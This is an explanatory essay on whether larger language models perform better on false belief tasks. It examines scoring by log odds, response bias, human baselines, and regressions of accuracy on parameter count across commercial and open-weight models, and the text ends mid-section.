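# Does scale make language models more sensitive to what others know? What correlations with parameter count can and cannot show

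## How sensitivity to another's knowledge is measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, until the probabilities fit a very large collection of writing. Much of that writing is about people who know some things and not others. For about a decade, researchers have asked whether a program that learns only from text picks up some of the human ability to track who knows what.

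Several recent studies report that models with more parameters do better on stories that require sensitivity to what others know. It is less clear what this finding means, partly because large models usually differ from small ones in more than size. The effect of a confound, a property that varies with size and also affects performance, can be mistaken for an effect of size. Most of the evidence also comes from one kind of test, much of it from a single set of 192 short passages, and a model can improve on those passages in one sense but not in another.

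### The task

In a false belief task, someone moves an object, with or without a character's knowledge, and the test-taker has to work out where that character will look for it. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave an early version to children around 1980. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes to the playground, and while he is out his mother moves it to a green one. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) recounts that none of the three-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard when asked where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Children who point to the green cupboard know where the chocolate is but wrongly assume that Maxi knows too.

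Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote the 192 passages for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, published in *Cognitive Science* in 2023. They wrote new stories so that none could have appeared in the training text of the model they tested. In one story, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Then Anna comes in. In the True Belief version, Anna moves the book to the basket while Sean watches, and Sean then goes to the kitchen for something to eat. In the False Belief version, Sean goes to the kitchen first, and Anna moves the book while he is away. In both versions, Sean comes back wanting to read more, and the last sentence stops just before the location: "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

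The box is the Start location and the basket is the End location. Start is the right answer in the False Belief version, because Sean has no reason to think the book has moved. End is the right answer in the True Belief version. Sean leaves the room in both versions, so a reader who always named the old location when somebody left would get every True Belief passage wrong.

Later studies reused the same materials. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on them, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used them to test copies of models that developers had saved at successive points in training.

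### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

There are 12 scenarios like Sean's. Each comes in 16 versions, because four features vary independently and each has two values.

| Feature | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge state | True Belief: the character sees the move | False Belief: the character does not see it |
| Knowledge cue | Explicit: "thinks the book is in the" | Implicit: "goes to get the book from the" |
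| First mention | Start location | End location |
| Most recent mention | Start location | End location |

That makes 96 passages for each knowledge state, and 48 for each pairing of a knowledge state with a cue. Small rewordings change the order in which the locations appear. In one story that Rivière and colleagues reprint, David either stores wine in the garage and then gets a drink from the fridge, or does these in reverse order. Marta later moves the wine "out of the garage and into the fridge" or "into the fridge from the garage". Every passage names each location exactly twice, so a model can't infer the answer by counting mentions.

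Psychologists call this arrangement counterbalancing, and it is meant to keep simple shortcuts from scoring better than chance on average. A program that always names the location mentioned last is right in half of the False Belief passages, where that location is Start, and in half of the True Belief passages, where it is End. A program that always names the first location also scores 50% in each condition. One that always names the object's real position gets all the True Belief passages right and all the False Belief ones wrong, which is 50% overall. The precaution was worth taking because GPT-3, the commercial model in the 2022 study, did lean towards Start when the passage mentioned Start first.

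Counterbalancing leaves one confound, because the two knowledge states have to differ in some of their words (Sean "watches" in one version, and Anna acts "while he is away" in the other). A model might link such words to an answer without tracking what Sean knows.

### From probabilities to a score

A person who takes the test writes down a word. With a model, researchers can read off the probability of every candidate word at the point where the passage stops. Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" a probability of 0.10. The remaining 0.60 goes to other words, and the scoring ignores it. What counts is the log odds, the log probability of the Start location minus the log probability of the End location:

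log odds = ln 0.30 − ln 0.10 = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The value is positive when the model favours Start and negative when it favours End. Each additional unit multiplies the ratio of Start's probability to End's by about 2.7. Researchers calculate accuracy from the sign alone, counting a positive value as correct in a False Belief passage and a negative value as correct in a True Belief passage. So the 1.10 above is correct if Sean was in the kitchen and wrong if he was watching.

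The studies differ in some details. Rivière and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so the same pair of probabilities gives 1.58 instead of 1.10. The base doesn't change the sign of the log odds, so it doesn't affect accuracy, but readers have to convert log odds to the same base before comparing their sizes across papers. Rivière and colleagues also count an exact tie as correct in the True Belief condition. Models split some words into pieces, and Trott and colleagues add up the log probabilities of the pieces in both the 2022 and the 2026 study. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also correct for the chance that the word continues, since "basket" could be the start of "basketball".

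Comparing only two words could overstate a model's accuracy, because its most probable word may be neither of them. In the one case where Trott and colleagues checked, this made little difference. GPT-3 scored 74.5% on the two-word comparison and 73.4% when its single most probable word counted as its answer.

### Sensitivity, accuracy and response bias

Sensitivity is how far a model's answers or log odds change when only what the character knows changes. Response bias is a tendency to favour one location regardless of that knowledge. Accuracy depends on both, so higher accuracy in larger models need not mean greater sensitivity.

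An invented model, A, has log odds of +3 in every False Belief passage and +1 in every True Belief passage. The information that Sean saw the move lowers its log odds by 2, which cuts the ratio of Start to End from about 20 to 1 down to less than 3 to 1. This is a large response to the relevant information, but both log odds are positive, so model A prefers Start in all 192 passages. It gets 96 of them right, an accuracy of 50%. Three more invented models show how loosely accuracy and sensitivity are related.

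| Invented model | Log odds, False Belief | Log odds, True Belief | Difference (sensitivity) | Midpoint (response bias) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | 2 | +2 | 50% |
| B | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| C | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 50% |
| D | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |

A and B are equally sensitive to what Sean saw, but A also has a preference for Start that B lacks. A and C have the same accuracy, although C's answers don't depend on Sean's knowledge. D is always right, but by a very small margin. If small models resembled A and large ones resembled B, accuracy would rise steeply with parameter count while sensitivity stayed the same.

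Real models' answers vary more from passage to passage, so their scores are less clear-cut, but strong bias is still fairly common. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. At the end of its main training, and with the implicit cue, it got every True Belief passage right but only 4% of the False Belief passages. It was naming the End location almost regardless of the story, which the True Belief score alone would not have revealed.

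A short derivation shows what accuracy can and cannot reveal here. Let F be the share of False Belief passages in which a model prefers Start, and T the share of True Belief passages in which it prefers Start. Start is correct in the False Belief condition, so accuracy there is F. In the True Belief condition Start is wrong, so accuracy there is 1 − T. The two conditions contain equally many passages, and overall accuracy A is therefore the plain average:

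A = [F + (1 − T)] / 2

Multiplying by 2 and subtracting 1 gives

F − T = 2A − 1

The difference in Start answers between the two conditions is therefore accuracy on a different scale. In the 2026 survey, Trott and colleagues compare models with people on both accuracy and this difference, which they use as an approximate effect size. For the models, each measure can be calculated from the other, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence about them.

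In this equation, a model that ignores the knowledge state has F equal to T, so its accuracy over the full balanced set is 50% however biased it is. Bias can therefore hide a model's sensitivity, as it does in model A, but it cannot raise an insensitive model's accuracy above 50%. It can do so within a single condition, as in model C, which scores 100% on the False Belief passages.

Trott and colleagues measure sensitivity from the log odds themselves rather than from right and wrong answers. They fit a regression that predicts a language model's log odds in each passage from the knowledge state, the cue and the two orders of mention. The regression lets the effect of the knowledge state vary by scenario, which is sensible because the 192 passages are built on 12 plots and so are not independent trials. They then refit it without the knowledge state. If the predictions get worse by more than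 chance would explain, the language model counts as sensitive. A heavily biased model can pass this test and still answer only about 50% of passages correctly.

Comparing the *size* of log odds differences between models is riskier, because some models spread their log odds more widely than others on any material. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text came from an AI. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation of the log odds ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 in base models and from 0.61 to 2.89 in the versions with further training. A shift of 2 would be more than three standard deviations in any of the base models, but less than one in the further-trained version with the widest spread.

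Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says yes, offers a measure that works from the shares F and T. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applies the theory to language models' factual judgements, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to their refusals of unsafe requests. Carried over to the false belief task, the standard formulas are

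d′ = z(F) − z(T)  and  c = −½ [z(F) + z(T)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, d′ stands for sensitivity and c for bias. A model that prefers Start in 99% of False Belief and 85% of True Belief passages has a d′ of 1.29 and an accuracy of 57%. An unbiased model with the same d′ would reach 74%. The measure has its own troubles. Model A defeats it, because both of its shares are 1 and z is then infinite, so users of the formula have to adjust extreme shares. The formula also assumes that the underlying evidence is equally spread out in both conditions, which was not so in the three models that Cacioli tested. The studies of the 192 passages report log odds and accuracy instead.

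### The human baseline

Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each a dollar to read one passage. The unfinished last sentence appeared on a new page, and participants typed one word to complete it. As an attention check, they also answered two questions about where the object really was at the start and end of the story.

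The exclusions were severe. Trott and colleagues removed 13 people who were not native speakers of English, 513 who got at least one attention check wrong, and 17 whose answer named neither location. That left 613, of whom 82.7% answered correctly, and later studies of these passages have used that figure as the human standard. (The paper also reports 313 False Belief and 317 True Belief trials, which add up to 630. The surplus is exactly 17, so these counts probably date from before the last exclusion.)

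People's accuracy was 55.8% with everyone included. Under the lenient rule, which drops only the answers that named neither location, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. By the equation above, the gap between conditions in people's Start answers is about 65 percentage points under the strict rule and about 46 under the lenient one. Whether people outperform a given model can depend on which rule is used.

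The strict exclusion rule selects people partly for a skill the test requires, because the attention checks ask where the object was, and a reader who has lost track of that can hardly work out where Sean will look. A model's score, by contrast, includes all 192 passages. There is still a fair case for the rule, since Trott and colleagues fixed it before they saw the data, and three quarters of the wrong answers to the attention checks named neither location, as one would expect from bots or from people rushing through for the $1 payment. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) reuse the same human data in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* and acknowledge that attention checks could inflate human scores. When another task in their collection lost 70% of its Mechanical Turk data to exclusions, they ran it again with students, but they kept the original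 responses for the false belief passages.

The 82.7% is best read as the performance of attentive readers, though it is uncertain how much the selection raised the figure. The choice of human baseline affects whether models reach the human level, but not whether larger models do better than smaller ones, since that comparison involves only models.

### Terms for describing models

Parameter count, the number of learned weights in a model, is the usual measure of its size, and "7B" in a model's name means 7 billion parameters. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models of similar size can be trained on very different amounts of text. Rivière and colleagues list a 12-billion-parameter model called Pythia that was trained on 299 billion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that was trained on about 5 trillion in its first stage, nearly seventeen times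 as many.

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name. Its members usually share much of their data, architecture and training method, but differ in parameter count. Many families offer each size as both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, further trained to follow requests. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Completing an unfinished sentence suits base models better than instruction-tuned ones, so Trott and colleagues (2026) also presented the passages as questions to 21 instruction-tuned models. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

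Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it, and read its probabilities directly. A fully open model also comes with its training data, which is needed to check whether the model was trained on the test passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3 and established that it did not contain the 192 passages. Developers of closed commercial models generally publish neither weights nor data, and often not even a parameter count, but the first evidence that size matters for these passages came from closed models.

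## Comparisons among commercial models

### The GPT-3 series

OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Trott and colleagues had preregistered an analysis of a single model, text-davinci-002. After completing that analysis, they gave the 192 passages to a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each size, from ada (about 350 million parameters) to davinci (about 175 billion).

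The smallest models did no better than chance. Base davinci got 60.4% of the passages right, and text-davinci-002, its instruction-tuned counterpart, got 73.4%. Trott and colleagues took this as a sign that the task needs "large, powerful models", and that still larger ones might do better.

The 13-point gap between the two davinci scores is not evidence for that, however, because both models have the same nominal size. The gap must come from something else that OpenAI changed, most obviously the instruction tuning. Base davinci scored only about 10 points above 50%, so by this rough accounting, a 500-fold increase in parameters raised accuracy slightly less than further training did at a constant size. Tuning was not enough by itself either, since text-ada-001, the smallest tuned model, had the lowest score in the series.

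The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap between small and large models. Each model had to produce the missing word itself, so one that wrote "kitchen" was marked wrong even if it gave "box" a higher probability than "basket". Trott and colleagues found that this mattered little for text-davinci-002, but they did not report the same check for the small models, which seem more likely to write something unrelated to the story.

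OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the four commercial models, so the figures are estimates from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models. EleutherAI ran the models on standard tests and matched their scores to those that OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of known size. On one test of predicting a passage's last word, for example, ada scored 51.6% and the published 350-million-parameter model scored 54.3%. EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not "ironclad". Because the size estimates are based on test scores, plotting false belief accuracy against them partly compares one kind of performance with another.

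A later OpenAI document supports most of the estimates. As quoted in a thread on the company's user forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, it lists davinci at 175 billion parameters, curie at 6.7 billion and babbage at 1 billion, with no entry for ada. The same thread cites a paper that puts ada at 2.7 billion, nearly eight times EleutherAI's figure. Nobody doubts the order of the four models, but an estimate of how much each increase in size helps also depends on how much the models differ in size.

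### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, compared 11 models, nearly all from OpenAI. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to others. Half of the 40 tasks involved a moved object, like Sean's book. The other half involved a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate" that a character called Sam finds and does not open.

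Each task had eight scenarios: a false belief story, three controls in which the character has no reason to be wrong, and a reversed version of each of these four. Every scenario came with one prompt about the facts and another about the character's belief. A model solved the task only if it got all 16 prompts right.

Models of up to 6.7 billion parameters solved none of the tasks. Three models that Kosinski lists at 175 billion parameters solved 5% (January 2022), 20% (November 2022) and 20% (March 2023). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do, but it solved 60% of the moved-object tasks.

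Kosinski presents the comparison as a test of what happens as models grow "larger and more sophisticated", and calls GPT-4 the "latest and largest" of them. Yet the results chart lists GPT-4's size as unknown, and the rise from 5% to 20% occurred among models with the same listed parameter count. Release date fits the results at least as well as size does. The preprint's abstract says "smaller and older models" solved no tasks, while the abstract of the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), mentions only older ones.

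All-or-nothing scoring also makes the progress look more abrupt than it may have been. If a model gets each prompt right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves a 16-prompt task with probability p¹⁶.

| Accuracy on each prompt | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3% |
| 83% | 5% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 98% | 72% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real errors cluster within tasks. By this calculation, though, raising the score from 20% to 75% requires raising accuracy from about 90% to 98%, and a model with 70% accuracy would most likely solve none of the 40 tasks. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that small models are insensitive to what a character knows.

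The strict rule had a good purpose. The November 2022 model solved 60% of the tasks when only the false belief stories counted, but 20% once Kosinski added the true belief controls. Much of its earlier success could have come from a response bias, a simple tendency to predict that characters are mistaken.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, using nested statements such as "I think that you believe that she knows". *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* published the study in January 2026, but the models tested date from 2023 or earlier. The models judged 140 statements about seven short stories as true or false. Half involved two to six nested mental states, and the other half were factual statements of matching complexity.

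| | Parameters | Instruction-tuned | Nested mental states | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 35 billion | No | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Yes | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | No | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | Yes | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Yes | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| People | – | – | 90.4% | 97.5% |

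The human row draws on more than 29,000 responses, but the score is based on the majority answer to each statement, so it reflects the group's collective performance rather than a typical person's.

Street and colleagues conclude that size and performance are positively related, because the two best models were also the two largest. For GPT-4's size, they use an estimate of 1.7 trillion parameters, which they trace to a Substack post. They also note that PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same size and original training and differ only in later tuning. They suggest that the potential for such reasoning appears somewhere between 175 and 540 billion parameters but needs tuning to bring it out.

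Such a threshold is possible, but five models provide little evidence for it. PaLM and Flan-PaLM differ by 25 points, and the two davinci models by 13, although the models in each pair are the same size. The untuned models, LaMDA and PaLM, differ fifteenfold in size, but the 9-point difference between them was not statistically significant. The evidence for a threshold comes mainly from GPT-3.5 and Flan-PaLM, which are both instruction-tuned but come from companies that used different data and tuning.

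Tuning probably helped in large part by teaching the models how to answer true-or-false questions, since it raised accuracy on factual statements by 34 points, more than on statements about nested mental states. The untuned models had trouble with the format. LaMDA answered "true" to every statement, and PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when the question listed that word first but 47% when it listed it second.

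### Where the strongest models stand

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* showed that by 2024 GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false-belief tests. More recent results are for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do.

An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a task in which people's own knowledge can influence their predictions about someone else. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character should look and about 0% to the object's real location, whether its reasoning was set to low, medium or high. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, gave the right container 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

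In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would leave somebody with a false belief. The published differences between groups imply that GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people about 55% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 about 36%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic sells at a lower price, scored 11 percentage points higher than Opus 4.1.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games in which a player gains by anticipating an opponent. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in one game and outperformed them at a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. The abstract attributes differences among the models to "provider and size", but OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of their models used in the study.

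Strong performance on stories and games does not carry over to every task that involves beliefs. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues (2025) used 13,000 questions to test whether 24 models could tell belief from knowledge and fact. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) gives the example of a user who says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The right answer is 10%, but a model will often explain that the idea is a myth.

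Models fail to acknowledge false beliefs mainly when the user holds them. According to the press release *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* on Scimex, models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the belief was the user's ("I believe that..."). When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."), their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. For older models the figures were 38.6% and 15.5%. A model that can report Mary's mistake evidently has some way to separate belief from fact, so its trouble with the user's mistake looks more like a habit of correcting people, which tuning might well instil. The release groups the models by date, so it doesn't show whether size contributed to the improvement.

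### Why closed models give no slope on size

Calculating a slope on size, meaning the gain in performance for a given increase in parameters, requires knowing the parameter counts. In Kosinski's study, GPT-4 solved 55 percentage points more of the tasks than its predecessor. That gain came with an almost tenfold increase in size if GPT-4 has 1.7 trillion parameters, but with little more than a doubling if it has 400 billion.

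It is uncertain even whether newer commercial models are larger than older ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* infers the sizes of closed models from how fast companies serve them and what they charge. Writing when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's best model, Epoch AI guessed that it had around 400 billion parameters, significantly fewer than the original GPT-4, and that many other leading models were smaller still. If these guesses are roughly right, a chart that treats each new release as a larger model puts some models in the wrong order by size. Even when sizes are public, larger models don't always score higher. On a false belief measure in *OmniToM* (2026), a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored 85.8 and one with 123 billion scored 80.3.

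The comparison would be weak even if companies disclosed every parameter count, because they also withhold most details of data and tuning. The two same-size pairs, davinci with text-davinci-002 and PaLM with Flan-PaLM, show that tuning alone can change scores by 13 to 25 points. Outsiders also can't check whether a recent model was trained on the test. Street and colleagues withheld their stories from the 2024 preprint for this reason, but the journal version includes them in its supplementary material. The 192 passages and Kosinski's tasks have been public for years.

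Researchers who test a model through a company's interface are also testing more than its parameters. The company may put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the researcher's text without showing it. Such instructions can greatly affect a model's performance. When Sohail and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 18.5, well below the human level, to 27.8, about equal to it. Across the three models that played with and without this step, the prompt accounted for more of the variation in payoff than the choice of model did.

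Some closed systems don't provide the log probabilities needed to calculate log odds. Street and colleagues had to leave out Google's Gemini for this reason. Its accuracy can still be scored, but accuracy no longer distinguishes models of different sizes when they all score near 100%. The original GPT-3 models can't be measured again more carefully, because OpenAI shut them down in January 2024.

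Closed models remain good evidence that a language model can reach the human level on these tasks. Street and colleagues called for tests on more models, with public parameter counts and known training, to learn what size contributes. Open-weight models have public parameter counts, though not always known training, and by 2026 there were enough of them for Trott and colleagues to test 41.

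## A survey of 41 open-weight models

Trott and colleagues conducted the 2026 survey mainly to learn whether the human ability to reason about beliefs could come partly from exposure to language. Each model gives one estimate of how much a learner can pick up from text, so a sample of 41 gives a range of estimates to compare with the human result. It also lets researchers test which properties of a model are associated with a higher score.

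The sample contained 20 base models and 21 instruction-tuned ones from several families. The paper came out as a preprint in February 2026 and in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July. The July version's abstract reports the same number of models and the same main findings.

### Testing each model

Trott and colleagues tested each language model separately, by fitting the regression of its log odds with and without the knowledge state. Statisticians call it a mixed-effects regression, because it estimates one overall effect and also lets that effect differ among the 12 scenarios. The usual statistic for comparing the two fits is

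LR = 2 (ln L₁ − ln L₀)

where L₁ is the likelihood of the data under the full regression and L₀ the likelihood without the knowledge state. If the knowledge state had no effect, LR would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20. For GPT-3, Trott and colleagues had obtained 18.6 in the original study.

A 5% false-alarm rate per test is too lenient for 41 tests. If none of the models were sensitive and the tests were independent, about two would pass anyway, and the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 88%. Trott and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of tests. A common way to do this is the Holm–Bonferroni method, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if there were no effect. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/41, the next below 0.05/40, and so on until one fails. With 41 models, this raises the threshold for the largest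 LR from 3.84 to about 10.

Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) passed. The test did not show that the other 27 are insensitive. A model whose log odds shifted slightly but fairly consistently might reach an LR of 6, which would be enough to pass if it were the only model tested, but not when 41 are tested. Twelve scenarios are also few for detecting a weak effect.

The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, or about 108 of the 192 passages, compared with 96 for guessing. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, scored 74.5%, or 143 passages. It matched text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model in the original study, with about a thirteenth of the parameters.

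### Accuracy and parameter count

To find out what distinguished the better models, Trott and colleagues fitted one more regression, in which each language model was a single data point:

accuracy = a + b₁ log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ log₁₀(training tokens) + b₃ (1 if instruction-tuned, 0 if not)

The three properties together accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.44). Only the coefficient for parameters was statistically significant (0.08, standard error 0.02).

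Accuracy in this equation runs from 0 to 1, so 0.08 means a gain of 8 percentage points, or about 15 more passages out of 192, for every tenfold increase in parameters. Because the equation uses logarithms, the predicted gain is the same from 1 to 10 billion parameters as from 10 to 100 billion. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 12 points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since models from the same family tend to answer alike and are not really independent.

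The abstract describes the result as "increased sensitivity" in larger models, which is accurate for their answers. On a balanced set of passages, an 8-point increase in accuracy means that the gap between the two conditions in how often a model prefers Start grows by 16 points. The regression does not establish that larger models' log odds are also more sensitive, because its outcome is accuracy, not the effect of the knowledge state on each model's log odds. A weaker response bias could raise accuracy even if the log odds responded no more strongly to what Sean saw.

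Training text and instruction tuning may still have an effect even though their coefficients are not significant. The effect of the amount of training text is hard to estimate in a sample like this, because models in the same family are often trained on the same amount. The four Pythia models that Rivière and colleagues list range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, but their developers trained them all on the same number of tokens. Adding another size of Pythia to a sample therefore helps researchers estimate the effect of size but barely helps with the effect of the amount of text.

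For instruction tuning, the published averages point to a sizeable difference. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%. For all 41 to average 56.4%, the 20 base models must have averaged about 53.3%:

(41 × 56.4 − 21 × 59.4) / 20 ≈ 53.3

The 6-point gap is about three quarters of the regression estimate for a tenfold increase in parameters. Some of it may be due to differences in size between the tuned and base models, which the regression adjusts for. The rest may be real but too variable from model to model to reach significance in a sample this size.

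Further training may have improved OLMo 2 13B considerably. This model had the highest score in the survey, and it was evidently the tuned version, since the highest score among tuned models matches the overall maximum to within rounding. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the same model at the end of its main training, before any tuning, and their figures average 64%. The two teams calculate word probabilities slightly differently, and the model went through another stage of training between the two versions, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change from that stage. Even so, a gain of around 10 points at a constant size would be larger than the gain associated with a tenfold increase in parameters.

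Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that size helps overall, and they describe their result as agreeing with the survey's. The direction of the effect is the same, but the two equations imply different curves. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measure size in billions of parameters, without a logarithm, and estimate that each additional billion raises the log odds of a correct answer (not of Start against End) by 0.05. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6, and going from 7 to 70 billion by about 23. In the survey's equation, either increase adds 8 points. The two studies are also not fully independent, because both use the same 192 passages and both include OLMo 2. In the 17-model study, the benefit was confined to the False Belief passages.

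### How far the slope reaches

The average model scored 56.4% and attentive human readers scored 82.7%, a gap of 26.3 points. If scores rise 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, closing the gap would take 26.3 / 8 ≈ 3.3 such increases, or about 1,900 times as many parameters. A hypothetical average-scoring model with 5 billion parameters would have to grow to nearly 10 trillion.

The answer depends heavily on the slope and the human baseline. This table uses the estimated slope and the approximate ends of its confidence interval, and the human scores under the strict (82.7%) and lenient (73.1%) exclusion rules.

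| Gain per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed to reach 82.7% | Tenfold increases needed to reach 73.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 8 points | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 12 points | 2.2 | 1.4 |

For the strict baseline, the range runs from about 150 times as many parameters to nearly 4 million times as many, which is too wide for a good forecast. A more basic problem is that the straight line can't hold at all sizes. Starting from the average model, it falls to 50%, the score of an insensitive model, after less than one tenfold decrease in size, but models much smaller than that should stay near 50%. Going up, it passes 100% after five and a half tenfold increases. The real relationship must therefore flatten at both ends, and it may be steeper than 8 points per tenfold increase somewhere between them.

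The regression also compares different existing models rather than following one model as it grows, and a developer who trains a larger model usually changes the data and the training method as well. Progress also didn't have to follow the regression line. OLMo 2 13B is 8 points below the strict human score and already above the lenient one, and commercial models had reached the human level on other false belief tests by 2024.

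The slope also fits poorly with the original GPT-3 series. A 500-fold increase in parameters brought those base models only about 10 points above chance, whereas the survey's slope implies a gain of about 22 points. The scoring could explain part of the mismatch, because the GPT-3 models had to produce the missing word themselves.

### Seven larger models

Trott and colleagues tested seven larger models separately, through a paid service run by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 72B. Accuracy ranged from 57.8% for the instruction-tuned Mixtral to 73.4% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.

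All seven models were sensitive to the knowledge state, compared with 34% of the main sample. This supports the link with size, although the significance threshold may have been less strict for the seven. Their reported likelihood ratios were all above 6, and a value only just above 6 can be significant after a correction for seven tests but not after one for 41. Even if one or two of the seven would have missed the stricter threshold, the proportion of sensitive models would still be much higher than in the main sample.

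Adding the seven to the main sample would raise the share of sensitive models from 34% to 44% (21 of 48). The 34% therefore depends on which models the researchers included, and a survey with more small models would have lowered it. Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they tested, and say it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would look like.

Accuracy gives less support to a steady gain from size. The tuned Llama 3 70B got two fewer passages right than OLMo 2 13B, although it has more than five times as many parameters and the survey's slope predicts a lead of about 6 points. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' data, OLMo 2 32B averages 73% at the end of its main training, about 9 points above the 13B model at the same stage, while the slope predicts a gain of only 3. Such differences are to be expected because the regression leaves more than half of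 the variation unexplained.

Mixtral's low score is harder to interpret because its size is ambiguous. It has about 47 billion parameters, which makes it one of the larger models in the study, but it uses only about 13 billion of them for any one token, about as many as OLMo 2 13B has.

All seven had come out by the end of 2024, so none was state of the art when the survey appeared. Trott and colleagues deliberately left out closed commercial models. They thought these models might well do better, but a company's hidden instructions and tools would make it hard to tell how much of the performance came from learning to predict text.

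### Questions instead of unfinished sentences

Trott and colleagues used the unfinished sentence for every model to keep the comparison equal. They followed up with questions to see whether this format had lowered the scores of the 21 tuned models.

Each passage now appeared inside the model's chat template, the set of markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The message ended with a question, such as "Where does David think the wine is?", and the reply began "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers then compared the probabilities of the two locations as before. The location still had to be the very next word, so the model could not work through the story first, which many current models do before they answer.

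Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a difference of about five passages. The regression estimate was 3 points, with a standard error of 1 point (p = 0.03). The new format changed both the chat template and the question, so either could have caused the improvement. The highest score in this comparison, 74.4%, came from the original format, so an unfamiliar format doesn't explain why the best models fell short of the human score. But it may have led the main regression, which used only the unfinished sentences, to understate the benefit of instruction tuning by 2 or 3 points.

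### Predicting what people answer

Besides measuring accuracy, Trott and colleagues tested whether models give the same answers as people, including the wrong ones. They used each model's log odds to predict the choices people made in the original study. The best R-squared was 0.26, meaning that the model's log odds accounted for about a quarter of the variation in human responses. Larger models generally predicted people's choices better.

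Some of this agreement is trivial, because people are usually right and a model that is right more often will agree with them more often, even if it does badly on different passages. A second analysis controlled for this by first entering the knowledge state, the cue and the orders of mention into the regression, then adding the model's log odds. Any further improvement in fit has to come from something else the model and people share, such as doing worse on the same stories.

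The measure was the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which rewards a regression for fitting the data and charges it for complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

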